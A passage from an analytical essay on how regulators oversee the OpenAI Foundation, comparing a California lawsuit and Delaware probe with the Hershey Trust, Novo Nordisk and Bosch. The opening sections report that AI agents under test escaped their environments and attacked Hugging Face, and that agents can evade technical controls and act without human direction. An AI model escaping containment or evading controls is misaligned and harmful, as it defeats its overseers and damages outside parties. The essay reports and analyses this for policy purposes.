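A penalty of that size would hardly affect OpenAI. But the total will depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the rate, and courts may count them differently, especially in a case about misleading statements. If a judge counted each customer who relied on a false assurance as a violation, a million such customers would bring the total to $5 billion under the same formula.

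A large penalty would also, oddly, make the Foundation pay the government out of money meant for its charitable purpose, at the request of the official who protects that money. In a charity-law case, by contrast, directors who misuse assets repay the charity.

The state may struggle to recover profits. Tests do not generate income, so the state would have to connect OpenAI's income to the alleged violations, perhaps by arguing that customers paid for its products because they believed its safety claims. Hugging Face's repair costs would not count as money to be returned, because OpenAI never received it.

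The court orders are therefore the most valuable remedy for safety. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test environments properly, monitor agents while they run and report escapes. If OpenAI disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt. But Bonta would need to propose specific measures, since "test your models safely" is too vague to enforce. An order could also come too late for the models that OpenAI is testing now unless Bonta gets a preliminary injunction, which Musk failed to get.

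The table compares the two claims Bonta chose with the two that were available to him as a charity regulator. The first two rows are based on Xinhua's and IBTimes UK's accounts of the complaint.

| Route | What the state must prove | What it could win |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | Court orders, penalties, return of money, surrender of profits |
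| Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with rights that many people share | An order to end the danger |
| Breach of the MOU | The Foundation broke a particular term | Probably an order to carry out the term |
| Charity law | Directors breached their duties, or the charity acted against its purpose | Orders to follow the purpose, repayment to the charity, removal of directors |

### OpenAI's reply

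Pusateri's main answer is that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their own systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, which gives his argument some support. He also says that since July OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

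The argument that competitors have the same problem isn't much of a defense to the unfair competition claim, since a company can mislead the public even if that is true. It could help OpenAI more on the nuisance claim, where the company might argue that testing dangerous models is useful and that nobody yet knows how to do it without some escapes. But if everyone in the industry knew that agents escape, it is harder to call the Hugging Face attack a surprise.

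OpenAI's own publications may also help the state's case. The Los Angeles Times quotes OpenAI describing the attack as evidence that, "without proper safeguards," capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. No court has ruled on any of this.

### Why a charity regulator used consumer law

The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the MOU, the SSC or the Foundation's charitable purpose. They describe OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" and treat the Foundation and the company as a single actor. Bonta could still raise the mission through the unfair competition claim, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice.

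In his public remarks, Bonta presented the case as enforcing rules that apply to everyone. "Whether it's a car or a toy," he said, a business should not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards," according to NPR. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as demanding "innovation that follows the law — no matter the product or the company." This suggests he wanted a ruling he could use against other developers, since a win based on OpenAI's charitable purpose would be of little use against a company like Meta, which has no such purpose.

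The other likely reasons are inferences. The simplest is that the MOU does not cover what went wrong. It has no term on isolating test environments or monitoring agents, so apart from the paragraph on information, Bonta would have had to rely on the vague promise in paragraph 12.

A charity claim would have been harder to prove. The agents presumably ran on OpenAI Group's computers and at its expense, so Bonta would have to show what the charity's own directors did wrong. To do that, he would need to learn what the SSC knew and when, and he says OpenAI has not given him enough information. Under *Kirby*, judges also leave most decisions to a charity's board.

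Consumer law also avoids an argument about which state's law applies. OpenAI could make that argument if Bonta sued over how a Delaware charity's directors do their jobs, and its May letter to him left that option open (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would have much more trouble arguing that California may not stop a San Francisco company from misleading Californians.

Bonta may also have wanted to avoid drawing scrutiny to his own agreement. If he claimed that the Foundation had failed to control its company, critics could answer that they had warned him about this in 2025. This is speculation, but an elected official would probably have considered this risk.

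In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued several OpenAI entities, including the Foundation and OpenAI Group, over ChatGPT under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to the complaint from the Florida Office of the Attorney General. *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, from Open Class Actions, reports that the suit also named Altman personally. Florida has no MOU with OpenAI and no special role in supervising its charity, but it sued under much the same kind of law as Bonta did. So far, Bonta's year of negotiating over the mission has not given him a claim against OpenAI that other states lack.

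California also has an AI law, SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but the complaint's caption doesn't cite it. After the attack, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

### The Foundation as a defendant

Bonta could have sued only OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. Also naming the Foundation doubles the possible penalties and means an order could bind the body that appoints the company's directors. It puts the Foundation in an awkward position, too.

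In 2025 the Foundation told two attorneys general that it would control the company and that its SSC could require safety measures or halt a release. Its natural defense is that it is a charity and does not run experiments, but the more it distances itself from the July tests, the weaker those assurances look. If it says instead that the SSC was closely involved, it will have to explain why the SSC let the tests continue.

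The lawsuit could therefore produce evidence for a charity claim, though it doesn't include one. Each side in a civil suit can demand documents and testimony from the other, so Bonta may learn whether the SSC saw the warnings. He would still have years to bring a separate charity case or to ask the court to let him add a charity claim to this one.

### Delaware's subpoena

Kathy Jennings has moved more slowly. Her office had served its own investigative subpoena on OpenAI by November 2, 2026, a year after she cleared the restructuring, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). A subpoena demands information and does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

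Still, Jennings may be better placed than Bonta to ask the charity-law question, because Delaware law governs the duties of the Foundation's directors. If she obtains the minutes of the SSC and the company's board, she can check whether anyone discussed containing the agents before July, and whether cost or speed influenced the decision. Such evidence would support a claim that OpenAI Group's directors broke the mission-only rule for safety decisions. Bonta does not need to prove that, because his complaint is about misleading statements and public danger.

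## The Hershey Trust and the Pennsylvania attorney general

For decades, Pennsylvania's attorneys general have supervised a charity that controls a giant business, a task that is fairly new to Bonta and Jennings. The Hershey Company is a foundation-controlled company, meaning that a charity or other foundation holds most of its votes. Its controlling charity is a trust for a boarding school. The attorney general's office has stopped a sale of the company and forced trustees out.

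### How a school came to control Hershey

Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, created a trust in 1909 to endow a school for orphans. After Catherine died, he added most of his fortune to the trust in 1918, including a controlling stake in his chocolate company. He also built a town around the factory, with a hotel, a theater and a hospital. The Milton Hershey School now houses and teaches children from poor families for free.

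The trustee is Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also manage the school. According to Hershey's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026), the trust company could cast 79.0% of the votes in March 2026, although the school's trust owned 28.0% of the shares. Most of those shares are Class B stock, which carries ten votes a share. The trust company therefore controls a business with a minority of its shares, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

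Three of Hershey's 11 directors also sit on the trust company's board. One of them, Maria Kraus, chairs Hershey's board and has chaired the boards of the school and the trust company, according to Milton Hershey School (2026).

### Why the trustees wanted to sell

In 2002 the trust had more than half its money in Hershey, so trouble at the company would have hurt the school's funding. The trust held 77% of the votes and 31% of the common stock, according to Fox News' *Trustees contest court order blocking sale of Hershey Foods*. On July 25 the trust company announced that it was exploring a sale of its controlling interest "to comply with its fiduciary responsibilities to diversify" (Education Week, 2002).

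The financial case for diversifying was strong. Klick and Sitkoff (2007), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, describe the risk of depending on one company as "uncompensated," because an investor can avoid it by diversifying without expecting to earn less. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan.

The legal case for diversifying was weaker than the trust company's announcement implied. Pennsylvania introduced a duty to diversify in 1999, but the legislature exempted existing trusts, so Hershey's trustees were free to diversify but not required to by the 1999 law.

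The school's alumni and many of the town's residents opposed the sale. So did the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor.

### How the attorney general stopped the sale

On August 12 Fisher asked the Orphans' Court, the county court that oversees trusts, to require its approval for any sale of control. Eleven days later he asked for an injunction to keep the trustees from committing to a sale before the court ruled. Hershey expected final bids within two or three weeks, and the trustees could have signed a contract a day or two after that.

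Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction on September 4. Hershey could go on collecting bids, but the trustees could not agree to sell.

Morgan's written reasons first addressed the sale's effect on the town. Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of Hershey, had testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and consider closing duplicate plants. Fisher could not prove that this would happen, but Morgan thought the likelihood was enough, since a court could hardly undo a completed sale.

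In 2002 Morgan also thought the proposed sale looked "excessive and unnecessary" for any need the trust could foresee. In 1999 the school's leaders had told the same court that the trust had more income than the school would ever use. About $750 million had built up, and they wanted to spend some of it on an institute to study the problems of needy children. The court refused because the institute fell outside the founders' purpose.

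He also asked why the trustees had not proposed selling some shares while keeping control. Based on the 2026 figures, the trust could cut its stake from 28% of the company to 15%, the lowest level at which Hershey's charter preserves the ten-vote shares, and still have about 64% of the votes.

The trustees appealed, and the Commonwealth Court upheld the injunction on September 18 by four votes to one in *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*. The court considered only whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds" for his order. The trustees had argued that protecting the public does not entitle an attorney general to block a lawful sale of trust assets. The majority called this an important issue but did not decide it.

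Judge Pellegrini dissented and would have ruled for the trustees. In his view, an attorney general may enforce a trust's terms but may not use the trust to protect people it was never meant to serve. The Hersheys' deed gave the trustees control of investments, and Pellegrini found nothing in Morgan's three precedents that let the state pursue "some non-trust goal." He also objected that Morgan had barred even an "understanding" with a buyer, so the trustees could not negotiate a deal and bring it to court for approval. If Fisher could step in before the trustees had decided anything, he could do the same at every charity in Pennsylvania.

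The trustees abandoned the sale that month, and the share price fell to $65. They had received a bid from Wrigley, the gum maker, and a joint bid of about $10.2 billion from Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes. On October 16 Morgan lifted the injunction, since there was no longer a sale to stop, and ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice if it planned to sell control again. Only four of the board's members lived near Hershey, and Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* quotes Morgan's view that the members were "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve."

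As in Musk's case, no court decided the main legal question. But Fisher, unlike Musk, got a preliminary injunction, which was enough to end the sale.

### The statute that followed

The legislature soon gave the attorney general clearer authority. A law that took effect on November 6, 2002, covers charitable trusts that have most of their beneficiaries at one principal location in Pennsylvania and voting control of a listed company that came from the founder. That describes the Hershey trust almost exactly. According to Justia's *2021 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2021), which includes amendments from 2004:

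- When trustees make investment decisions, they must consider the company's economic impact on the community.
- They must notify the attorney general at least 60 days before completing a deal that gives up voting control, and have the company notify its Pennsylvania employees at least 30 days before.
- If the attorney general sues within 30 days of receiving the notice, the trustees may not go ahead simply because the 60 days have run out.
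- To win, the attorney general must prove that the company does not need the deal to stay viable. He must also show that the deal would break the state's rules on prudent investment or impair the trust's charitable purpose.

The statute goes further than OpenAI's promise of 21 days' notice, and it binds the trustees whether or not they agree. But it is not a veto, because the community's interest is only one of eight factors, and trustees who weigh it seriously and still decide to sell may well have followed the law. The statute also protects trustees from liability for selling, at a reasonable price, shares they don't need for control, so they can partly diversify.

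In *Prudence Perverted*, Harvey Dale, a charity-law scholar at New York University, called Fisher's position "ill-advised" and complained that the legislature had ratified it by statute.

### The schoolchildren or the town

On appeal, Fisher's deputy, Jerry Pappert, argued that the trust had a duty to the public as well as to the school, according to PLANSPONSOR. Morgan agreed that an attorney general may ask whether a trustee's decision harms the public, even if the deed allows that decision. The harm he described was to Hershey's employees and the townspeople. His main point about the pupils was that they already had enough money.

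Klick and Sitkoff argue that stopping the sale harmed the children. They estimate that it destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth, of which roughly $850 million belonged to the trust. They based these figures on how far Hershey's shares moved beyond what the wider market would explain, both when the trust announced the sale and when it abandoned it. A local lawyer who had organized protests told The New York Times that "our cash cow is safe." The remark supports their view that the town had come to treat the trust's investment as its own.

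The estimate is probably a fair guide to what shareholders lost, but it doesn't measure the loss to society. Buyers pay a premium partly because they expect to cut costs, which in this case could have meant cutting jobs in Hershey. Some of the $2.7 billion would have come at workers' expense.

It is also unclear what another $850 million would have done for the pupils. The trust already had far more income than it spent, and the school had only about 1,300 pupils, so more money would have helped children only if the school had admitted more of them. Diversifying would have protected the school against a collapse at Hershey, but no collapse has happened. The trust was worth about $12 billion by 2016, though a diversified trust might have done as well or better.

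So the attorney general's intervention protected the town more than the school. The best defense of it is that Milton Hershey cared about both. He kept almost all of the trust's assets in the company until he died in 1945, put the school next to the factory, and told the trustees to prefer children from the surrounding counties. A judge could reasonably conclude that he wanted the school, the town and the company to stay together. Still, the deed made the school the beneficiary, and Pellegrini had a point that helping the neighbors was not the trust's purpose.

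Morgan's approach is also hard to reconcile with *Holt*, under which an attorney general should look to a charity's purpose rather than the public benefit. Morgan let Fisher challenge the sale because it might hurt the public, even though it may have been consistent with the trust's purpose.

This conflict between beneficiaries and neighbors would mostly disappear at OpenAI. Its charity is meant to benefit all of humanity, so anyone an unsafe model might injure is already a beneficiary, and Bonta or Jennings could defend them without Morgan's theory. But an elected official can still be tempted to favor voters over other beneficiaries. OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California seems to serve much the same kind of local interest that Fisher was protecting.

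### Trustees' pay, conflicts and terms

The office has also intervened three times over the trustees' own conduct.

| Agreement | What prompted it | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Complaints from alumni that the trust was diverting money from orphans | Restricted conflicts of interest among the people running the trust |
| 2013 | A former board member's allegations of financial irregularities | Limited trustees' pay and the number of seats they could hold at affiliated organizations |
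| 2016 | Suspected breaches of the 2013 pay limits, high spending and long-serving trustees | Removed half of the ten trustees, limited terms to ten years, capped pay and required notice of new trustees |

In 2003, barely a year after the first agreement, the attorney general's office and the trust changed it so much that the Pennsylvania Supreme Court later described the change as "essentially rescinding" it. *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2016) describes the 2003 document more favorably, as a settlement to limit self-dealing, but reports critics' complaint that questionable spending continued after it.

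The attorney general's office reached the 2013 agreement after an investigation without public hearings and imposed no penalties, according to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*. Three years later, the office was investigating whether the board had complied. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attorney General, Hershey Trust reach tentative deal* (2016) reported that the trust had meanwhile spent millions of dollars investigating itself. During the same period, Mondelez, a rival snack maker, made an unsuccessful $23 billion bid for Hershey.

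This time the office asked for resignations, and it could have asked the Orphans' Court to remove trustees if talks failed, according to Fortune (2016). In July the two sides agreed that three trustees would leave by the end of 2016 and two more by the end of 2017. The agreement set directors' pay at $110,000 a year, with cost-of-living increases. The trust also had to give the office 30 days' notice before electing a new director, and disclose the candidate's résumé and any ties to existing directors, according to FOX43's *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016). Fortune reported that the board would grow from 10 members to 13, so with the five departures and one recent resignation, the trust had nine seats to fill.

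The 2016 agreement was the strongest of the three because it changed who was in charge, while the earlier limits on pay had left the same people to interpret them. The notice of new trustees is also useful because it lets the attorney general's office object before someone joins the board. The notice terms in OpenAI's memorandum do not cover new directors.

According to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*, Kathleen Kane, the attorney general, could not practice law that year because she was under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it. She was later convicted and resigned. Her staff finished the negotiations, but the episode shows how much a charity's beneficiaries depend on one public office working properly.

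### The alumni who tried to sue

The alumni association, which former pupils formed at Milton Hershey's request in 1930, had spent years pressing for the 2002 agreement and helped pay for the investigation that led to it. When the attorney general's office gave up most of the agreement's terms a year later, the association sued to restore them and asked the court to appoint someone to represent the pupils.

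The trial judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing, but the Commonwealth Court reversed by four votes to three. The majority, in an opinion by Pellegrini (*In Re Milton Hershey School*, 2005), found that the association had a special interest in the trust. It applied a five-part test whose factors include misconduct at the charity and the attorney general's effectiveness.

President Judge Colins, who had written the 2002 opinion upholding Fisher's injunction, dissented. He warned that the association's suit would interfere with the attorney general's duties. Pellegrini, who had tried to limit the attorney general in 2002, tried in 2005 to give someone else a chance to enforce the trust.

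The attorney general's office appealed alongside the trust and won. In *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the alumni association lacked standing because it "loses nothing and gains nothing" from the case. The deed does not mention the association, and it ends a child's benefits at graduation, so most of the association's members are no longer beneficiaries. The justices did not want a "shadow board" of graduates challenging the trustees' decisions. They told the association to take its complaint to the attorney general, even though the complaint was about the attorney general's own decision.

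The ruling fits the narrow view of special interest that most other states take. It is also hard on the pupils. They are the trust's beneficiaries, but they are children who live at the school, and few are likely to sue the people who run it. The association knew the school well and had already been right once about the trustees. OpenAI's former employees are in much the same position as the association.

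### How Hershey makes and sells chocolate

None of these rulings, agreements or laws set rules for how Hershey makes or sells its products. A Pennsylvania attorney general may have used charity powers to do that, but no such case stands out in the long record of disputes over the trust. According to *Charitable Trusts and Organizations and the Role of Pennsylvania's Attorney General* (2018), an outline of the office's work, the attorney general's lawyers review trustees' accounts, investments, fees and distributions, as well as mergers and sales. They also weigh the cost of enforcement and usually choose the cheapest option that works, which helps explain why so many Hershey disputes ended in negotiated agreements.

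In 2026 a grandson of the man who invented Reese's Peanut Butter Cups accused Hershey of changing the recipe. Hershey says it will bring back the classic recipe in 2027, which he calls a stall (Gioino, 2026, *‘You can’t trust the Reese’s logo’*). Several of his cousins say he doesn't speak for the family. Even if he is right, an attorney general would struggle to turn the complaint into a charity case. The Hershey Trust exists to support a school, so the recipe would matter only if the change cost the trust money.

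OpenAI's charitable purpose covers what its company builds, so a regulator would have a much better argument for intervening over an unsafe model than over Hershey's candy. But the Hershey cases give that regulator little practical guidance, because Fisher and his successors dealt with sales, salaries and board seats and never had to judge whether a product was safe.

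## Foundation control of Novo Nordisk and Bosch under Danish and German law

Pennsylvania's attorneys general stepped in at the Hershey Trust when something had gone wrong, and each time they had to negotiate or go to court. In Denmark, a government agency permanently supervises foundations that control businesses, and they need its permission to change their charters. One such foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. The main owner of Bosch, the German engineering company, is also a charity, but no foundation regulator oversees that charity.

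### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk through its wholly owned investment company, Novo Holdings. According to *Our organisational structure* by Novo Holdings, Novo Holdings has 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3% of the votes. It controls a second listed company, Novonesis, in the same way.

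Novo Nordisk has two kinds of shares. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* explains that an A share carries ten votes and a B share carries one. The A shares make up 107.5 million Danish kroner (DKK) of the company's nominal capital and the B shares 339.0 million, so the A shares' part of the vote is:

(107.5 × 10) ÷ (107.5 × 10 + 339.0) = 76%

Novo Holdings owns all of Novo Nordisk's A shares and enough B shares to hold 77.3% of the votes. Other investors can buy only B shares, which trade in Copenhagen and New York.

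The foundation can therefore elect Novo Nordisk's directors without other shareholders' support, because shareholders' meetings generally decide by simple majority. Amending the company's articles, however, generally takes two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, according to the *Corporate governance* chapter of Novo Nordisk's annual report. Novo Holdings has 28.1% of the capital, so shareholders with a little over 14% could block an amendment it supported by voting against it.

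According to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, the foundation has two objectives, to provide a stable basis for the companies' business and research and to support scientific and humanitarian causes. Owning the companies is therefore part of its purpose as well as a source of money for grants. Its articles forbid it to sell the A shares, and it cannot change the articles alone. By contrast, Hershey's trustees were free to sell in 2002, and the OpenAI Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares whenever it chooses.

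The foundation also has less reason to sell than Hershey's trustees had. Novo Holdings received DKK 15.4 billion from the Novo companies in 2025, according to its *Annual Results 2025*, but it also has a separate investment portfolio worth DKK 238 billion.

### The Danish Business Authority's powers

Denmark's Act on Commercial Foundations (*Lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, Lovtidende), as passed in 2014, covers foundations that run a business or control a company. The founder irrevocably gives up the assets for purposes stated in the charter, and nobody outside the foundation owns them.

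The Danish Business Authority reviews the registration of each new commercial foundation and supervises it afterward, according to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024). The Act, whose current text is in the state's legal database, Retsinformation (2025), sets out the Authority's powers.

The board of a commercial foundation can propose a change to its charter, but the Authority decides whether to allow it, even if the charter gives the board the right to make amendments. A change to the purpose or the rules on grants also needs the consent of the Department of Civil Affairs. The board must also get the Authority's consent before taking any extraordinary step that could put the charter or the foundation's survival at risk.

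The Authority can demand any information it needs for its work. At the foundation's expense, it can appoint investigators who can question the foundation's management about the whole corporate group. If managers ignore their duties toward the Authority, it can impose daily or weekly fines until they comply. The Authority also has a source of information besides the board, because the foundation's auditor must report a breach of the Act or the charter at once, unless the breach is trivial or the foundation corrects it immediately. The OpenAI Foundation's agreement with California does not give anyone a duty to report breaches in this way.

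The Authority can also remove a board member without going to court, on grounds that include proven unsuitability and conduct that makes the member unworthy of the post. If a foundation fills a seat in a way that its charter doesn't allow, the Authority makes the appointment itself. It can also cut board pay that it considers too high, whereas Pennsylvania's attorney general had to negotiate two agreements to limit board pay at Hershey.

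Several rules are meant to keep a company from running the foundation that owns it. A subsidiary's managers may not appoint members of the foundation's board, and a subsidiary's executive may not chair the foundation unless the Authority makes an exception. Under these rules, Sam Altman could sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board but could not normally chair it. The rules do not forbid people to sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, as most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors do.

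Any single member of the board or executive can demand a board meeting, and a member who disagrees with a decision can have the objection written into the minutes. At an AI developer, a regulator could use those minutes to find out who had warned about a release and when.

In practice, much of this supervision concerns routine governance. Fundats (2024), a Danish publication on foundations, reproduces a decision about the Emilie og Peter Lunds Fond, whose chair had done work for the foundation beyond the role of chair. The Act restricts such work because it can concentrate power in one person and weaken control. Boards must also report every year on whether they follow each official governance recommendation and, if not, why, as Lauritzen Fonden does in its *Statutory report on foundation governance* (2024).

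### Complaints and lawsuits in Denmark

The Act doesn't specify who may complain about a foundation. Anyone can presumably write to the Authority, but outsiders have no right to make it act. The section on complaints covers only appeals against official decisions, which go to the courts or, within four weeks, to an appeals board. Demands for information and decisions to start an investigation can't be appealed to the board, so a foundation has one less way to delay them.

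Outsiders cannot sue on the foundation's behalf either. If managers have harmed the foundation, only its board or the Authority can decide to sue them for damages. In California, a single director can sue under section 5142, but in Denmark that director would have to persuade either a majority of the board or the Authority. Denmark has a much stronger regulator than California, but fewer people who can act if the regulator does nothing.

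That dependence may grow under a bill that the business minister, Martin Lidegaard, introduced in June 2026. *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026) would end the Department of Civil Affairs' role in changes of purpose. The stated reason is to speed up these changes, which now require two agencies to agree. The bill would also put more responsibility on boards, for example by letting them decide whether they need an independent valuation before giving away assets other than cash.

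Some parts of the bill would maintain or tighten control. It would allow a change of purpose only if the existing clause is impossible or difficult to follow, or has become inappropriate. It would state explicitly that a board has a duty to fulfill the purposes in the charter. Auditors would have to report any significant breach, even one the foundation had already corrected.

### Replacing Novo Nordisk's board

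In October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would step down. The company had been losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. The board had proposed adding a few new members, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change, and they could not agree. At an extraordinary shareholders' meeting in November, Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, became the company's chair.

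The foundation got what it wanted in less than a month, without a lawsuit, but the board became less independent. According to Novo Nordisk, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors counted as independent after the vote. The company planned to have at least four independent directors after its annual meeting in March 2026.

Some investors worried about one person leading both Novo Nordisk and the foundation that controls it. Other shareholders own almost 72% of the company and depend on independent directors to object if the foundation's interests differ from theirs. The best answer to this concern is that the foundation can't sell as a dissatisfied investor usually would, because its articles oblige it to keep control. Replacing the directors is therefore its main option when the company performs badly.

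The Danish Business Authority does not appear to have been involved. Electing directors is an ordinary use of a foundation's votes, so it would not normally need the consent required for extraordinary steps. Sørensen also did not need an exception to hold both posts, since the chair of a company's board is not one of its executives.

The OpenAI Foundation has the same power over OpenAI Group's directors but would find it harder to use. The directors who left Novo Nordisk were independent, so the foundation's leaders did not have to dismiss themselves, as most of the OpenAI Foundation's leaders would have to do. Novo's foundation also acted because the business was doing badly, which an owner can quickly see in the share price. A company that neglects safety may be doing well commercially when its foundation needs to step in.

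### Bosch's separation of money and votes

At Bosch, by contrast, a charity called Robert Bosch Stiftung GmbH holds 94% of the capital, and Bosch itself and a company owned by the Bosch family hold the rest. But most of the votes belong to Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, a limited partnership whose task is to safeguard Bosch's long-term existence and, above all, its financial independence.

The Bosch family's position shows how far voting rights at the company are separated from financial ownership. In December 2020 the family announced that it would transfer its stake of about 7.4% to two nonprofits but keep 0.001% of the shares, with around 7% of the votes, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020). The Industrietreuhand would hold the remaining votes, about 93%.

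The charity deliberately gave up its votes. According to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution*, it is funded by dividends and stays out of business decisions. The document quotes Hans Merkle, then head of Bosch, as saying in 1972 that this separation let the charity work for the common good "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices as such."

Bosch's split between votes and money makes sense for a charity that makes grants from a manufacturer's profits. It would defeat the point of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group in order to question its practices. An AI developer could copy the split and still protect a mission, but only if the body with the votes had to serve that mission. At Bosch, that body is the Industrietreuhand, and its task is to protect the company.

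### Why German foundation supervision does not reach the Bosch charity

An organization can call itself a "Stiftung", German for foundation, without having that legal form. The Robert Bosch Stiftung is a limited liability company (GmbH), as its audited accounts for 2025 confirm. Germany's states supervise foundations in the strict legal sense, which have no owners and need official approval to change their statutes. The Bosch charity falls outside that supervision because a limited company has shareholders, who can normally amend its articles themselves.

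The tax office instead checks whether a charitable company qualifies for its tax exemption. It examines whether the articles commit the company to charitable purposes, whether the company spends its money on them, and whether anyone is profiting improperly. If the company fails, it can lose the exemption and owe back taxes. That is a serious threat to a charity that receives Bosch's dividends, but the tax office cannot remove a director or veto a transaction, and it would have no reason to ask how Bosch makes its products.

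The Robert Bosch Stiftung, Bosch's largest shareholder, lacks the votes to direct the company, and no foundation regulator supervises it. The arrangement's stability depends mostly on the contracts and articles of association that separate voting rights from rights to profits, and on the people in the Industrietreuhand.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

Studies have generally found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as others, although in theory they should be less well run. A foundation's board members do not get richer when the company does well, and nobody can buy the company to replace bad managers. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) reviews the international evidence on this form of ownership, which is common in northern Europe, above all in Denmark.

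Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann then asked why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), they used data from 2003 to 2008 to score more than a hundred Danish companies on "managerial distance", meaning how clearly the foundation's board is separate from the company's management. Companies with more distance tended to perform better. The paper's explanation is that people who are not running the business judge its results more objectively.

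The comparison with other companies probably makes foundation ownership look somewhat better than it is. Founders tend to give away businesses that have already succeeded, so a foundation often starts with a better company than the average investor does. This is less of a problem for the finding on distance, which compares foundation-owned companies with one another. But good performance could be the cause of the distance, since a foundation may be more willing to leave a company alone when it is thriving.

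If the finding applies to OpenAI, the large overlap between its two boards is a weakness even from an investor's point of view. But the study measures growth and profit, and separation between the boards could affect safety differently. A separate board is freer to stop a release, though it may know less about what the company is testing. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee may attend the company's board meetings but has no seat, an arrangement between overlap and full separation.

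### A standing supervisor and an attorney general

Denmark and the United States differ mainly in when the state gets involved. The Danish Business Authority decides on certain steps before a foundation takes them, while an American attorney general usually has to find out about a step and then sue to stop or undo it. The table compares the Act, as Retsinformation publishes it, with California's position with the OpenAI Foundation.

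| | Danish Business Authority | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Change of mission | Needs the Authority's permission, and for now a second agency's | 21 days' notice of a change to the company's mission, then a lawsuit |
| Information | Can demand it, appoint investigators and impose running fines | Subpoenas, and "timely information" under the MOU |
| Removing a director | Can do it directly, subject to appeal | Must ask a court |
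| Risky transactions | Must consent first if the charter is at risk | Must persuade a judge to block them |
| Who else can sue for the charity | Its board | Directors, officers, members and approved relators, among others |

The Danish system would have avoided some of the uncertainty over OpenAI's restructuring. An agency with the Authority's powers could have refused consent if the plan endangered the charter, without relying on investors' fear of a lawsuit. OpenAI would then have had to appeal.

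An agency that supervises the same foundations year after year may grow comfortable with them, and Lidegaard's bill describes the Authority as an adviser to boards as well as their controller. Danish civil servants don't run for office, so they avoid one of the pressures Mike Fisher faced when he opposed the Hershey sale. But if the agency is too lenient, nobody else has standing to correct it, whereas Musk, though a flawed plaintiff, got a charity's conduct in front of a jury.

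### Whether these supervisors can act on product safety

Neither country's foundation rules cover the safety of what the companies sell. The Danish Business Authority enforces the Act and the charter, but the charter does not require Novo's foundation to vet medicines. Medicines regulators do that, and they would do it the same way whoever owned Novo Nordisk. In Germany, Bosch supplied engine software that carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests, and in 2019 Stuttgart prosecutors fined it €90 million for failures of supervision. They acted under ordinary law, much as Bonta did with the claims he chose in November 2026.

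A Danish foundation with OpenAI's mission would differ because its charter would mention safe AI. The Act requires a foundation's board to serve only the foundation's purpose and interests. If the board plainly neglected that purpose, the Authority could order it to comply and could send investigators with technical expertise at the foundation's expense. But its orders would go to the foundation's management or auditor, not to the company that built the model. It would also first have to decide that a hurried test breached the charter, which is much less clear than a breach caused by an improperly filled seat.

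### Proposals for AI companies

Scholars have compared OpenAI with these foundations but have not developed the comparison into a detailed proposal for supervising AI developers. According to Copenhagen Business School, Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in an op-ed that OpenAI's revised structure increasingly resembles a European enterprise foundation (their term for a foundation that controls a business), whereas Anthropic's governance centers more on its mission. They see foundation ownership as a way to combine long-term control over a mission with more strategic flexibility.

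In a longer paper, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg discuss OpenAI and the clothing company Patagonia alongside Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex. They call for legal reforms that would balance a business's financial sustainability with the integrity of its mission.

The OpenAI Foundation resembles Novo Nordisk's foundation in funding grants from its stake in a company, but grantmaking is only half of its purpose. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* quotes the board's chair, Bret Taylor, saying that as the company succeeds, the nonprofit's stake will be worth more and it can give more away. OpenAI's mission is about how the company builds AGI, and grants don't make up for building it dangerously.

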